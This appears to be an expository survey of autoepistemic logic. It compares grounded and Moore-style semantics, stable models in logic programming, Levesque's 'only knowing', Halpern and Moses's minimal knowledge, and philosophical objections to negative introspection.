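Denecker and colleagues explained the mismatch in work whose journal version appeared in 2003. They first asked how an agent could build up its beliefs step by step when some of its premises refer to what it does not believe, a question Moore had left open.

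An agent whose premises are p, ¬Kp → q and Kq → q should believe p and have no opinion on q. Because it believes p, it cannot derive q from ¬Kp → q, and it can derive q from Kq → q only if it already believes q.

The obvious procedure gives the wrong result here. It starts with all four worlds possible, keeps those in which the premises are true, and repeats this with the agent's new beliefs. At the start Kp is false, so ¬Kp → q requires q, and the only world left is the one where p and q are both true. In the next round Kp is true, so ¬Kp → q no longer supports q. But Kq is now true as well, so Kq → q still requires q. The agent therefore keeps believing q, even though it only came to believe q because Kp was false in the first round.

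Denecker and colleagues avoid this by allowing a world to be possible, impossible or undecided. Kp is true once p holds in every world not yet ruled out, false once p fails in some world already settled as possible, and unknown otherwise. A world changes status only when the premises are definitely true or definitely false in it.

| Stage | p and q true | only p true | only q true | neither true |
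|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 1. Apply what holds whatever the agent believes | possible | undecided | impossible | impossible |
| 2. Use the fact that Kp is now true | possible | undecided | impossible | impossible |
| 3. Assume ignorance | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |

At stage 1, the premise p rules out both worlds in which p is false. The world where p and q are both true satisfies all three premises whether or not Kp and Kq are true, so it is possible. In the world where only p is true, the premises hold if Kp is true and Kq is false, but neither Kp nor Kq is settled yet.

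At stage 2, p is true in both remaining worlds, so Kp is true and ¬Kp → q holds in the undecided world. The other premise, Kq → q, is circular, because whether it holds in the undecided world depends on whether that world is possible. If the world is possible, Kq is false and the premise holds there, so the world is rightly counted as possible. If it is impossible, Kq is true and the premise fails there, so the world is rightly counted as impossible.

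Stage 3 resolves the tie in favour of ignorance. The agent may declare undecided worlds possible if the premises then turn out true in all of them, but it may not declare them impossible on the same terms. Only ruling a world out requires a reason, so the agent ends up believing p with no opinion on q.

Denecker and colleagues obtain four accounts of autoepistemic belief from this one way of evaluating premises:

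- **Kripke-Kleene.** The construction stops when nothing more is forced, which in the example is at stage 2.
- **Well-founded.** The construction may also assume ignorance, as at stage 3.
- **Moore.** One guesses the whole set of possible worlds and checks it once, with no undecided worlds.
- **Stable.** One guesses the whole set, but then has to rebuild it. Starting with every world open, one removes worlds in which a premise fails. Conditions of the form ¬Kp are read off the guess, and conditions of the form Kp off the worlds still open. The guess stands if the rebuilding ends with it.

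Suppose we guess that the agent in the example believes both p and q. This guess passes Moore's check. In the stable account, rebuilding removes the two worlds where p is false and then stops. The premise ¬Kp → q does not apply because the guess includes p, and Kq → q does not apply because a world where q is false is still open. The rebuilt set has two worlds and the guess had one, so the guess fails.

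In the next table, "undecided" means that the construction does not settle whether the agent believes the sentence. An agent with no opinion, by contrast, definitely believes neither the sentence nor its negation.

| Premises | Kripke-Kleene | Well-founded | Moore | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b → Kb | ¬b | ¬b | ¬b | ¬b |
| Kp → p | p undecided | no opinion | no opinion, or p | no opinion |
| p, ¬Kp → q, Kq → q | p; q undecided | p | p, or p and q | p |
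| ¬Kp → q, ¬Kq → p | both undecided | both undecided | q, or p | q, or p |
| ¬Kp → p | p undecided | p undecided | none | none |

The older-brother argument reaches the same conclusion on all four accounts, so requiring groundedness does not affect it. The agent does not have to assume its ignorance, because the world without a brother satisfies b → Kb whatever the agent believes.

The four accounts also exist for Reiter's default rules, and Konolige's translation matches each one to its autoepistemic counterpart. Reiter's own definition corresponds to the stable account. Moore's corresponds to a looser version of default logic that Marek and Truszczyński had described in 1989. The translation was correct, but people had been comparing Reiter's definition with Moore's, and those two do not correspond. Gottlob's theorem still holds because it concerns Moore's expansions.

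The stable and well-founded accounts both exclude self-supporting beliefs and differ mainly when premises conflict. If the well-founded construction settles every world, as it does for Gelfond's stratified premises, its result is also the only stable one. Denecker and colleagues recommend writing premises of this kind where possible. They are suspicious of multiple sets of beliefs because incomplete knowledge is usually represented by one set containing several worlds, and several rival sets look more like an agent that does not know what to believe.

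Denecker and colleagues' method of evaluation does not allow arguing by cases, so it does not derive p from Kp → p and ¬Kp → p. A stronger method does, but it requires more computation. Apart from examples they built themselves, they know of no sensible set of premises in the literature for which the difference matters.

### Moore's intuitions and Moore's definition

In 2011 the same three logicians argued that Reiter had captured Moore's idea better than Moore did. They relied on a passage in Moore's 1985 paper that describes such premises as rules of the form "if certain sentences are theorems and certain others are not, then infer another sentence". Moore observed that one can safely apply the rules in stages when none of them has a "not" condition. Applied this way, the rule "if p is a theorem, infer p" produces nothing. But Moore's definition allows the agent to believe p, so it departs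 from his description in one of the simplest cases.

Moore used an equation instead of stages to handle "not" conditions. Denecker and colleagues agree that an acceptable set of beliefs must satisfy this equation, but argue that satisfying it is not enough. Reiter's definition, published five years before Moore's, agrees with the staged construction whenever there are no "not" conditions, and it still makes sense when there are.

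This view is convincing as far as rules are concerned. However, Moore also described an ideally rational agent whose beliefs are sound and complete, and his expansions fit that description exactly. His definition therefore fits only one of the two descriptions he gave of it. Denecker and colleagues accept that expansions are a legitimate account of such an agent, though one with a weaker idea of justification. They attribute the confusion to the assumption that the premises are all the agent knows, which can be formalized in several ways. For example, if the only premise is Kp, no rule derives p, so the premise is incoherent under the rule-based reading, but Halpern and Moses's logic of minimal knowledge allows an agent that believes just p.

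### Beliefs that make themselves true

Denecker and colleagues also offer a defence of self-supporting beliefs, using the placebo effect. A patient accepts two premises:

K(I am getting better) → I am optimistic

I am optimistic → I am getting better

Moore's definition gives two expansions, one in which the patient believes that they are getting better and one in which they have no opinion. The grounded accounts allow only the second. Yet people recover partly because they expect to, and Denecker and colleagues suggest that taking the pill moves the patient from having no opinion to believing that they are getting better. They describe self-confidence in the same way. In their example, a scientist who believes that she can solve hard problems is happy, which makes her relaxed, which makes her able to solve them.

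These cases differ from the bridge, whose safety does not depend on what anyone believes. "If I believe it is safe, it is safe" can therefore be true of the bridge only by luck or because the believer has other evidence. The patient's premises describe a causal effect of the belief. If they are correct, the belief will be true once the patient holds it, so the patient makes no mistake by holding it.

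Even so, a patient with no opinion about whether they are getting better can infer from the premises only that they will be if they come to believe it. Something else has to cause the belief, and in the example it is the pill. The placebo effect therefore supports Moore's definition as a description of the belief states an introspective agent could remain in without error. It does not show that the agent could infer the belief from what it accepts, which is the question groundedness is meant to answer. There may be good practical reasons to adopt a belief that would make itself true, but none of these logics represents such reasons.

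### "Not" in logic programs

The grounded reading has had its largest practical effect in logic programming, where Prolog's treatment of "not p" is called negation as failure. Gelfond's reading of "not p" as ¬Kp had explained negation as failure only for stratified programs. In 1988 he and Vladimir Lifschitz extended the idea to all logic programs with such negation and stated it without using K.

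Take a program with three rules, where ":-" means "if":

```
usual_room :- not moved.
moved :- announced.
announced :- moved.
```

The meeting is in the usual room unless the program can show that it has moved. It has moved if someone announced a move, and someone announced a move if it has moved. Gelfond and Lifschitz test a guess about which statements the program supports:

1. Delete every rule containing "not x" for some x in the guess, and delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
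2. Starting from nothing, work out what the resulting rules yield. If this is exactly the guess, the guess is a stable model.

If one guesses only usual_room, the condition "not moved" drops out and the first rule yields usual_room. The other two rules yield nothing, so the guess is a stable model. If one guesses moved and announced, the first rule is removed. Each of the remaining rules needs the other's conclusion, so they yield nothing and the guess fails. Likewise, in the stable account of autoepistemic belief, the guess determines only what the agent does not believe, and the agent has to derive its beliefs.

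Moore's own definition also gives this result under a different translation of the rules. Konolige's translation puts a K on every condition, so the last two rules become K(announced) → moved and K(moved) → announced, and an agent may believe both statements because it believes both. Gelfond put K only on the "not" conditions, which leaves announced → moved and moved → announced. Neither sentence mentions belief, so an agent cannot enter this circle by assuming that it believes something. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* reports that Moore's expansions correspond to stable models under Gelfond's translation. Under Konolige's, they correspond to supported models, which require only that every statement in the model has some rule whose conditions the model satisfies.

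A stable model lists what the agent believes. In the example, *moved* is missing from the model, so the agent does not believe the meeting has moved, though it may have. John McCarthy illustrated why this matters with a school bus at a railway crossing. Under the rule "cross if not train", the bus crosses whenever the driver has no information about trains. A safe rule would require the driver to know that no train is coming. Gelfond and Lifschitz later added a second kind of negation to express such knowledge.

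Programs can have several stable models or none, just as premises can have several expansions or none. This is inconvenient in Prolog, where the user wants one answer to a query, but answer set programming makes use of it. The programmer describes a problem so that each stable model, or "answer set", is a solution, and a solver searches for them. A program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another has 92 stable models, one for each solution. Planning, diagnosis and graph colouring problems can be written the same way. Doubts about multiple sets of beliefs do not apply here, because each model represents a candidate solution and need not be treated as a state of mind.

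An ordinary program of this kind cannot refer to all its answer sets at once, because "not p" concerns only the set under test. In the early 1990s Gelfond proposed epistemic logic programs, in which a rule can contain Kp, meaning that p is in every answer set. His first definition again allowed a belief to support itself. The single rule "p if Kp" allowed two collections of answer sets, and in one of them p was supported only by Kp. He revised the definition in 2011 to remove such cases.

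## The view that "this is all I know" should be part of the language

Moore's conclusions depend on the assumption that the agent starts from the given premises and nothing else. An agent that accepts b → Kb can conclude that it has no older brother only if b → Kb is its only premise. Moore's equation for stable expansions builds in this assumption, but a logician applies the equation to infinite sets of sentences from outside the logic. The agent has no sentence that expresses the assumption, and nobody can use it as a premise in a proof.

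In *All I Know*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (1987) objected that existing attempts to model nonmonotonic reasoning with logics of belief all needed some new property of this kind. To capture the same reasoning with the classical notions of satisfiability, validity and implication, he added an operator O to the language, where Oα means "α is all I believe". The older-brother argument then becomes the claim that O(b → Kb) implies K¬b. This is a sentence of the logic, so one can prove it or state that another agent believes it. Levesque published a longer paper, *All I know*, in 1990.

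The operator K cannot express "that is all", because Kp is true both of an agent that believes only p and of one that believes p and many other things. Aucher and Belle (2015) point out in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* that a modeller who uses K alone has to list what the agent does not believe as well as what it does. Op, which means that p is all the agent knows, covers both, since it implies Kp and also ¬Kq for any unrelated letter q.

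### Believing at least, and believing at most

Levesque built O from two operators, K and a new one, N. Kα means that the agent believes at least α, and Nα means that α is true in every world the agent has ruled out.

Suppose N¬α is true. Then α is false in every world the agent has ruled out, so the agent has not ruled out any world where α is true. It believes at most α. Putting the two parts together gives

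Oα = Kα ∧ N¬α

Zoe hears clucking from a yard she cannot see into. This leaves her with two possible worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. Both contain a hen, and neither of the worlds she has ruled out does, so "there is a hen" is all she believes about the yard. If she then climbs the fence and sees a dog, she rules out the world with only a hen. She still believes that there is a hen, but N¬hen is now false because the world she just ruled out contains a hen. All she believes about the yard is now "there is a hen and a dog".

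When α itself contains K, Levesque interprets K in the same way everywhere, using the agent's actual possible-world set. A world that the agent has ruled out therefore differs from the others in its hens and dogs, but not in what the agent believes. If B is the agent's set of worlds, Oα is true when

B = {w : α is true in w, with K read off B}

This is the possible-world version of Moore's condition for an expansion, with α as the only premise. The condition is still circular, since B appears on both sides, but the circularity is now part of a sentence's truth condition. Premises with no expansion need no special treatment. For example, O(¬Kp → p) is false of every agent, so ¬O(¬Kp → p) is a logical truth.

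If the language has infinitely many letters, no single sentence can distinguish one world from all the others, so removing one world from B may leave every ordinary belief unchanged. But if p is true in that world, Op becomes false. Levesque avoided this problem by considering only maximal sets, where adding any other world would change some belief. Halpern and Lakemeyer prove in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* that this restriction does not change which sentences are valid.

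### The axiom that links K and N

Levesque's axioms for a language without quantifiers, in Halpern and Lakemeyer's slightly altered version, are as follows:

1. All truths of propositional logic.
2. K(α → β) → (Kα → Kβ).
3. N(α → β) → (Nα → Nβ).
4. σ → Kσ ∧ Nσ, if every letter in σ is inside a K or an N.
5. Nα → ¬Kα, if α is objective and ¬α is consistent.

The two rules let one infer β from α and α → β, and infer both Kα and Nα from any theorem α.

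Axioms 2 to 4 give K and N the properties of belief in K45. They allow an agent to believe p while p is also true in every world the agent has ruled out, even when p could be false. Axiom 5 excludes this. If ¬α is consistent, α is false in some world. Either the agent considers that world possible, and Kα is false, or the agent has ruled it out, and Nα is false. The axiom therefore expresses the fact that every world is either one the agent considers possible or one it has ruled out.

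Axiom 5 also makes it possible to prove that an agent is ignorant of something. An agent that only knows p is described by Op, which includes N¬p. Since ¬p implies p → q, N(p → q) follows. Since p can be true while q is false, axiom 5 then yields ¬K(p → q). An agent that believed q would also believe p → q, so this agent does not believe q. The corresponding step in Moore's version of the older-brother argument relied on a fact about what is missing from the agent's beliefs, whereas here it is deduced from Op.

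Halpern and Lakemeyer found that axiom 5 is weaker than Levesque's semantics. The axiom requires every world to be in the agent's set or among those the agent has ruled out, but it allows a world to be in both groups. The same axioms are complete for models that allow this overlap. For Levesque's own models, they are complete only if the language has infinitely many letters. If p is the only letter, there is only one world where p is true, so an agent that considers p possible cannot have ruled out such a world. The formula ¬K¬p → N¬p is then valid, but it does not follow from the axioms. For a finite vocabulary, Halpern and Lakemeyer replace axiom 5 with a stronger one that defines N in terms of K.

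### Proving that Tweety flies

Let α be the sentence

bird ∧ (bird ∧ ¬K¬flies → flies)

or "Tweety is a bird, and if Tweety is a bird and I do not believe that Tweety cannot fly, then Tweety flies". An agent that only knows α believes that Tweety flies, and the proof is short:

1. By the definition of O, the agent satisfies Kα and N¬α.
2. α is true in every world where Tweety is a bird that flies. So ¬α implies ¬(bird ∧ flies), and by axiom 3, N¬α implies N¬(bird ∧ flies).
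3. Tweety could be a bird that flies, so axiom 5 yields ¬K¬(bird ∧ flies).
4. An agent that believed ¬flies would also believe ¬(bird ∧ flies). So this agent does not believe ¬flies.
5. By axiom 4, it believes that it does not believe ¬flies.
6. It also believes both parts of α. Together with step 5, these give K flies.

The same method proves K¬b from O(b → Kb). In every world that the agent has ruled out, b is true and Kb is false, so Nb holds. Axiom 5 then gives ¬Kb. The agent knows that it doesn't know b, so ¬b follows from its premise b → Kb.

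If the agent learns that Tweety cannot fly, then all it knows is α ∧ ¬flies, and O(α ∧ ¬flies) → K¬flies is also a theorem. This does not conflict with Oα → K flies, because Oα is no longer true of the agent. No theorem has to be withdrawn, and Halpern and Lakemeyer describe the logic as an ordinary monotonic one in which the nonmonotonicity is "hidden within" O.

The second half of α is again a completeness premise. Although they introduce examples of this kind with the phrase "birds typically fly", nothing in the proof concerns how many birds fly.

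### Self-supporting beliefs again

Levesque proved that an agent only knows α exactly when its beliefs form a stable expansion of α. For a single agent and a language without quantifiers, this is nearly immediate, because only-knowing and stable expansion place the same condition on B. Lakemeyer adds in *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* (2013) that the beliefs one can deduce from Oα are those found in every expansion of α.

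When premises have several expansions, an observer can conclude more from O than from the beliefs that the expansions share. The two expansions of ¬Kp → q and ¬Kq → p share the objective belief p ∨ q. But O applied to the conjunction of these premises entails Kp ∨ Kq, meaning that the agent believes p or believes q. This is more informative, since an agent can believe p ∨ q without believing either p or q.

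The theorem also means that O inherits the problem of self-supporting beliefs. Since Kp → p has two expansions, O(Kp → p) is true both of an agent with no opinion on p and of one that believes just p. If ⊤ stands for any logical truth, so that O⊤ means "I know nothing about the world", the result is a theorem:

O(Kp → p) ↔ (Op ∨ O⊤)

An agent whose only information is "the bridge is safe if I believe it is" may therefore be in the same state as one whose only information is "the bridge is safe". O depends on which worlds the agent has ruled out, not on its reasons for ruling them out, so critics of ungrounded beliefs can object to O as much as to Moore's equation. An observer can exclude the unsupported belief by writing O(Kp → p) ∧ ¬Kp, but this only stipulates which of the two states the agent is in.

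Levesque's proposal does not require accepting Moore's expansions, however. Belle and Lakemeyer report in *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) that Lakemeyer and Levesque showed in 2005 how to adapt only knowing to Reiter's default logic, in which such beliefs do not arise.

### Knowing that someone is a teacher, but not who

Levesque's language also has quantifiers, so it can express beliefs about individuals that the agent is unable to identify. In an example of Lakemeyer's, if all I know is that George's father is a teacher, then I know that someone is a teacher, but not who. The difference lies in the order of the operator and the quantifier ∃x, which means "there is an x such that":

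- K∃x Teacher(x): I believe that someone is a teacher.
- ∃x K Teacher(x): there is someone whom I believe to be a teacher.

In the second sentence, the quantifier outside K governs a variable inside it, which logicians call quantifying into a belief. To interpret such sentences, Levesque uses infinitely many standard names, each of which refers to the same individual in every world. The sentence ∃x K Teacher(x) is true if K Teacher(n) is true for some standard name n. "George's father" is not a standard name, because it may refer to different people in different worlds.

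Suppose that an agent only knows that someone is a teacher. Its set contains every world with at least one teacher. For any name n, one of these worlds has a teacher but n is not a teacher in it, so the agent does not believe that n is a teacher. As this holds for every name, ∃x K Teacher(x) is false. But every world in the set does contain some teacher, and the agent does not believe of that individual that they are a teacher. The agent therefore believes

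∃x (Teacher(x) ∧ ¬K Teacher(x))

The agent can describe its ignorance precisely as "there is a teacher whom I do not know to be one", even though it cannot name anyone. None of this follows from K∃x Teacher(x), since an agent that knows there is a teacher might also know who the teacher is.

Standard names make the agent unrealistically well informed in one way. If it believes of each individual that they are not a teacher, it also believes that nobody is a teacher (an instance of the Barcan formula), so it cannot suspect that it has left someone out.

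Quantifiers also cause problems for the axioms. A program can always determine whether a sentence of propositional logic is consistent, and so whether axiom 5 applies to it, but no program can do this for every sentence with quantifiers. Halpern and Lakemeyer showed in 1995 that Levesque's axioms for the full language are incomplete, so some valid sentences have no proof. Belle and Lakemeyer point out that no complete set of axioms could be recursive, which means that no program could always determine whether a sentence is an axiom.

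This limitation matters because the proposal's appeal was that ordinary proofs would replace conditions on infinite sets of sentences. In the language with quantifiers, one sometimes has to reason about the models directly, as in the argument about the teacher. Proofs in the system are still correct, and for propositional sentences the system works as Levesque intended.

### All that Bob knows, according to Alice

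The strongest reason for having O in the language may be that people reason about what others are ignorant of. Suppose Alice believes that all Bob knows is α, the sentence about Tweety. She should in effect simulate his reasoning and conclude that he believes Tweety flies. Moore's equation cannot express her premise, because the premise has to be a sentence she can believe and the equation is not a sentence of the language. If K₁ and O₁ are Alice's operators and K₂ and O₂ are Bob's, the supposition is K₁O₂α. Since O₂α → K₂ flies is a theorem, Alice believes it, and K₁K₂ flies follows.

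Alice can also hold defaults about Bob's beliefs. In an example from Halpern and Lakemeyer, all she believes is "unless I know that Bob knows my secret, he does not know it". One can prove that she believes Bob does not know the secret. If she finds out that he does, the default is no longer all she believes, and she comes to believe that he knows it.

The logic represents which agent is ignorant of what. Lakemeyer considers the case where all Alice knows is that p is true and that p is all Bob knows, or O₁(p ∧ O₂p). She then believes that Bob does not know whether she knows p, but it does not follow that she believes Bob thinks she does not know p.

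Halpern and Lakemeyer concede that one agent hardly ever knows everything that another knows. An agent could more realistically know everything that Bob knows about some subject, such as Tweety. Lakemeyer has developed a logic for "only knowing about" a subject, and it supports the same inferences.

Finding a good semantics for several agents proved surprisingly difficult. The operator N refers to everything that Alice has ruled out, so a model must contain every possibility she could have considered. For a single agent, these are just the ways the world could be. For Alice, they also include what Bob might believe, what he might believe about her beliefs, and so on. Ordinary models with several agents contain only some of these possibilities. For example, a model might have a single world, in which p is true and which Alice considers possible. K₁p is true there, but N₁p is also true because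 the model has no world that Alice has ruled out in which p could be false, and this violates axiom 5.

*All They Know* (Lakemeyer, 1993) uses one very large model, with a world for every complete and consistent description of the facts and of what each agent believes. These descriptions use K but not N or O. In this model, Alice can never be in a state where all she knows is that p is not all Bob knows. There is no good reason to rule this out, since Bob could truthfully tell her "p is not all I know", and she might know nothing else.

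The problem arises because no finite list of K-sentences can describe the state in which Bob only knows p. Any finite list that is true of that state is also true of a state where he knows p and something more. If all Alice knows is that p is not all Bob knows, she considers every state of this second kind possible. But in this model, if the states Alice considers possible include a match for every finite part of a description, they must also include the state that matches the whole description. She must therefore consider it possible that Bob only knows p after all.

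Halpern (1993), in *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents*, offered an alternative that allows Alice to be in this state. But as he and Lakemeyer later pointed out, it makes

K₁¬O₂p ∧ N₁¬O₂p

satisfiable. In that case, there is no state among those Alice considers possible in which Bob only knows p, and there is none among those she has ruled out either. The possibility has disappeared altogether, although it is a perfectly coherent one.

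In their joint paper, Halpern and Lakemeyer traced the difficulty to the condition on axiom 5. With several agents, the axiom has to apply to sentences about what Bob only knows. It applies only if ¬α is consistent, but whether a sentence about Bob is consistent may itself depend on axiom 5. They broke the circle by adding an operator Sat, meaning "it is satisfiable that", to the language. The axiom then becomes

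Sat(¬α) → (N₁α → ¬K₁α)

for any α that is not about Alice's own beliefs, with a matching axiom for Bob. This removes both unwanted results, and deciding whether a sentence is valid is no harder than in K45 with several agents. Halpern and Lakemeyer also extended Levesque's theorem about stable expansions to this setting. They were less satisfied with their models, whose worlds are sets of sentences consistent with the axioms. Someone who wants to know why the axioms are right learns little from a model built out of them.

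Belle and Lakemeyer later found a more natural construction, which builds an agent's beliefs in layers. At depth 1, Alice's state is a set of worlds. At depth 2, it is a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a depth-1 state for Bob. At depth 3, each pair contains a depth-2 state for Bob, and so on. Evaluating a sentence requires only as many layers as it has nested beliefs that alternate between Alice and Bob. Since the construction includes every state of a given depth, the possibilities Alice has ruled out are all the pairs not in her set.

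Belle and Lakemeyer also treat axiom 5 in layers. It applies first to sentences without N or O, whose consistency one can check in ordinary K45, then to sentences with one level of N or O, whose consistency one can check with the axioms already in place, and so on. The valid sentences are the same as Halpern and Lakemeyer's, which suggests that both pairs had found the right notion. Belle and Lakemeyer's models also allow quantifiers, and they have since used this version of only knowing in a logic of knowledge and action.

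The layered models cannot represent common knowledge because it needs unlimited depth: everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Aucher and Belle returned to ordinary models with several agents to include common knowledge and to express what a group only knows. Their operator has a degree, which sets how many levels of belief about belief "and nothing else" applies to.

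### Minimal knowledge and honest sentences

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses had already proposed a different account of "all I know" in 1984, before Moore's paper appeared in its journal version. They considered all the states in which an agent believes α, and picked the one with the fewest objective beliefs, which is the one with the largest set of worlds. This is minimal knowledge. For a set of worlds B to be a candidate, it need only satisfy

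B ⊆ {w : α is true in w, with K read off B}

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Only knowing requires the two sets to be equal.

The accounts agree whenever α is objective. For example, an agent that only knows p ∨ q leaves open every world where p or q is true. The accounts can differ when α contains K. Levesque tests whether B is too small by checking the worlds outside B one at a time while keeping the agent's beliefs fixed. Halpern and Moses compare B with other complete states, in which the agent has different beliefs, so K-sentences can have different truth values.

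Sometimes no state has the fewest objective beliefs. Halpern and Moses call α **honest** if the agent believes α in some state and holds that state's objective beliefs in every other state where it believes α. α is honest exactly when the agent still believes α in the union of all the sets of worlds in which it believes α.

The formula Kp ∨ Kq fails the test. An agent believes it if all its worlds make p true, or if all of them make q true. Combining these sets gives all the worlds where p or q is true. Some of these worlds make p false and others make q false, so an agent with this combined set believes neither p nor q, and Kp ∨ Kq is false. Two states are equally good candidates for the smallest state, one in which the agent believes just p and one in which it believes just q.

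Halpern and Moses call a sentence such as "I know p or I know q" dishonest because no fully introspective agent could truthfully claim that it was all they knew. If they know p, they also know that they know p, and so they know more than the disjunction. The label applies only to agents with immediate access to all their beliefs. A person can truthfully say "I know one of these two phone numbers, but I can't remember which".

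The definition also depends on comparing only objective beliefs, because no consistent stable set contains another. *Honesty in partial logic* (1996) identifies the choice of ordering as the main problem in defining honesty, and compares several orderings for a logic in which sentences can lack a truth value.

The two accounts give different results for some simple premises:

| Premise α | Only knowing α | Minimal knowledge of α |
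|---|---|---|
| p ∨ q | believes p ∨ q | believes p ∨ q |
| Kp | impossible | believes p |
| Kp → p | no opinion on p, or believes p | no opinion on p |
| ¬Kp → q | believes q, no opinion on p | dishonest |
| b → Kb | believes ¬b | dishonest |
| Kp ∨ Kq | impossible | dishonest |

**Kp.** An agent believes Kp exactly when it believes p, so the smallest state is the one in which it believes just p. In Levesque's sense, however, Kp cannot be all that an agent knows. If the agent believes p, then Kp is true in every world, including those where p is false, so it gives the agent no reason to rule those worlds out. The better answer depends on where the sentence comes from. If a colleague reports that Alice knows p, and we want the least she could know, the answer is p. If Alice herself is supposed to reason from Kp as a premise, it gives her no evidence for p.

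Minimal knowledge handles Kp → p better. An ideal reasoner already believes every sentence of this form, so being told one should not change its beliefs. On Halpern and Moses's account it doesn't, and the reasoner never forms the unsupported belief that the bridge is safe.

An agent that believes ¬Kp → q and does not believe p must believe q. So it believes ¬Kp → q exactly when it believes p or believes q, which makes this premise dishonest for the same reason as Kp ∨ Kq. Yet someone can sensibly say, "All I know is that the meeting is in the usual room unless I know it has moved", and only knowing yields the natural conclusion that the meeting is in the usual room.

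Minimal knowledge also fails on the older-brother premise, b → Kb. An agent believes this premise exactly when it believes b or believes ¬b. This again gives two separate smallest states, so the premise is dishonest and the agent cannot conclude that it has no older brother.

The common cause of these failures is that minimal knowledge depends only on which states include a belief in α. An agent believes ¬Kp → q in exactly the states in which it believes ¬Kq → p, which are those where it believes p or believes q. Halpern and Moses therefore have to treat the two premises alike, although someone who assumes that a meeting is in the usual room unless they know otherwise reasons differently from someone who assumes that it has moved unless they know otherwise. The logic of only knowing distinguishes the premises because it also depends on the worlds that the agent has ruled out. If the agent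 believes q and has no opinion on p, then ¬Kp → q is false in every world where q is false, which is a reason to rule those worlds out. ¬Kq → p provides no such reason, because Kq is true and the premise therefore holds in those worlds.

Halpern and Moses worked in S5 and Levesque in K45. Logicians once considered this difference important, but Halpern showed that it does not explain the disagreement, since for a single agent minimal knowledge is the same in K45, KD45 and S5. The choice does matter with several agents, where the original results carry over to K45 but not to S5.

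Minimal knowledge also remains a condition stated outside the language, which Aucher and Belle count as a disadvantage compared with O. The more serious problem for modelling autoepistemic reasoning is that it cannot produce the conclusions for which Moore designed his logic. It is a good account of how little an agent could know if it believes α, but modelling an agent that uses α to reason from its own ignorance requires something closer to only knowing, preferably with a version of O that excludes self-supporting beliefs.

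## The objection that a rational agent can be ignorant of its ignorance

All the accounts so far assume negative introspection, so an agent that lacks a belief always believes that it lacks it. Philosophers and economists have objected that even a perfectly rational agent can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't know it. Most of their cases concern knowledge, which unlike belief has to be true, so in this section Kp means "the agent knows p" and statements about belief are in words.

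### Mistaken beliefs

Suppose that Clara parked her car outside her house last night and has excellent evidence that it is still there, but someone stole it an hour ago. She does not know that the car is outside, because it isn't. By axiom 5, she would then know that she does not know this. But she thinks that she does know it, and she could not discover her mistake by reflection. Because of cases like this, Robert Stalnaker rejected negative introspection for knowledge, though his conditions on stable sets include it for belief.

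Frans Voorbraak proved a general result of this kind in 1993, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It combines axiom 5 for knowledge with the modest principles that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that an agent believes whatever it knows. Suppose that Clara believes she knows p but does not know it. By axiom 5 she knows that she does not know p, so she believes that too, and her beliefs contradict each other. It follows that nobody can be wrong in believing that they know something.

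Adding the principle that whoever believes p also believes that they know p makes belief and knowledge the same thing. Wiebe van der Hoek showed that giving up any one of the four principles prevents this, so axiom 5 is not the only one that could be rejected. But Voorbraak's result still holds without the added principle, and the other two principles are harder to doubt than axiom 5, to which Clara is a direct counterexample.

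Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded modern epistemic logic, rejected axiom 5 for a different reason. In his account, a state in which the agent has learned more counts as an alternative to its present state, but not the other way round. An agent that does not know p may therefore be unable to rule out that it knows p. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, construct a model with this feature. One player is about to make a move that will make p true, but nobody has told the second player which move to expect, so the second player does not know that p will be true. However, the second player's open possibilities in the model include a state in which they know the strategy and so know p.

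This is less convincing than Clara's case, because the second player has no opinion about the outcome and could presumably notice that. In general, an agent that always knows whether it believes something can be ignorant of its ignorance of p only if it believes p but does not know p, as in Clara's case. If it did not believe p, it would know that it did not, and could infer that it did not know p.

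### Inexact knowledge

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) concerns positive introspection. In his example, someone judges by eye the height of a distant tree that is 600 centimetres tall. They reason perfectly and know that their eyesight is inexact.

1. The observer knows that the tree is not 0 centimetres tall.
2. For each number i, they know that if the tree is i + 1 centimetres tall, they do not know that it is not i centimetres tall. Their eyes cannot detect a difference of one centimetre at that distance.
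3. Suppose they know that the tree is not i centimetres tall. By axiom 4, they know that they know this. With step 2, they can infer that the tree is not i + 1 centimetres tall, so they know that as well.
4. Repeating step 3 gives the result that they know the tree is not 600 centimetres tall. But it is.

Williamson blames axiom 4. Axiom 5 has to go too, since T and 5 together imply 4.

A possible-worlds model shows both failures. Suppose the tree is 600 centimetres tall and the observer can exclude only heights more than 10 centimetres from the true one. They then leave open everything from 590 to 610 centimetres, so they know that the tree is at least 590. But for all they know it is exactly 590, in which case they would know only that it is at least 580. They therefore do not know that they know it is at least 590. They also do not know that it is at least 595. But they would know this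 if the tree were 605 centimetres tall, which they cannot exclude, so they do not know that they do not know it.

One reply ties knowledge to normal conditions. Roughly, a person knows p if p holds whenever conditions are normal and their evidence is the same. Daniel Greco argued in 2014 that such accounts can be used to defend axiom 4. If whatever is normally the case is also normally normal, then someone who knows p knows that they know it. Carter (2018), in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*, objects that this defence needs an implausible assumption about how claims of normality iterate, and that without it we should expect counterexamples to axiom 4. Even if Greco is right, the reply supports only positive introspection. Conditions are not normal when Clara's car is stolen, and she still does not know that she doesn't know where it is.

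### Ignorance that one cannot discover

If an agent can be ignorant of its ignorance, one might hope that it could at least find this out. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proved that it cannot, provided its knowledge obeys the logic S4. This consists of axioms K, T and 4, with the rule that the agent knows every logical truth. An agent is ignorant whether p if it knows neither p nor ¬p. It is second-order ignorant if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. The proof is short:

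1. A second-order ignorant agent is also ignorant whether p. If it knew p, it would know that it knew p, by axiom 4, and so it would know that it was not ignorant. The same holds for ¬p.
2. The agent is therefore ignorant whether p and does not know that it is.
3. Suppose the agent knew that it was second-order ignorant. It could follow steps 1 and 2, so it would know that it was ignorant whether p and did not know that it was. In particular, it would know that it was ignorant. But what it knows is true, by axiom T, so it would also not know that it was ignorant. This is a contradiction.

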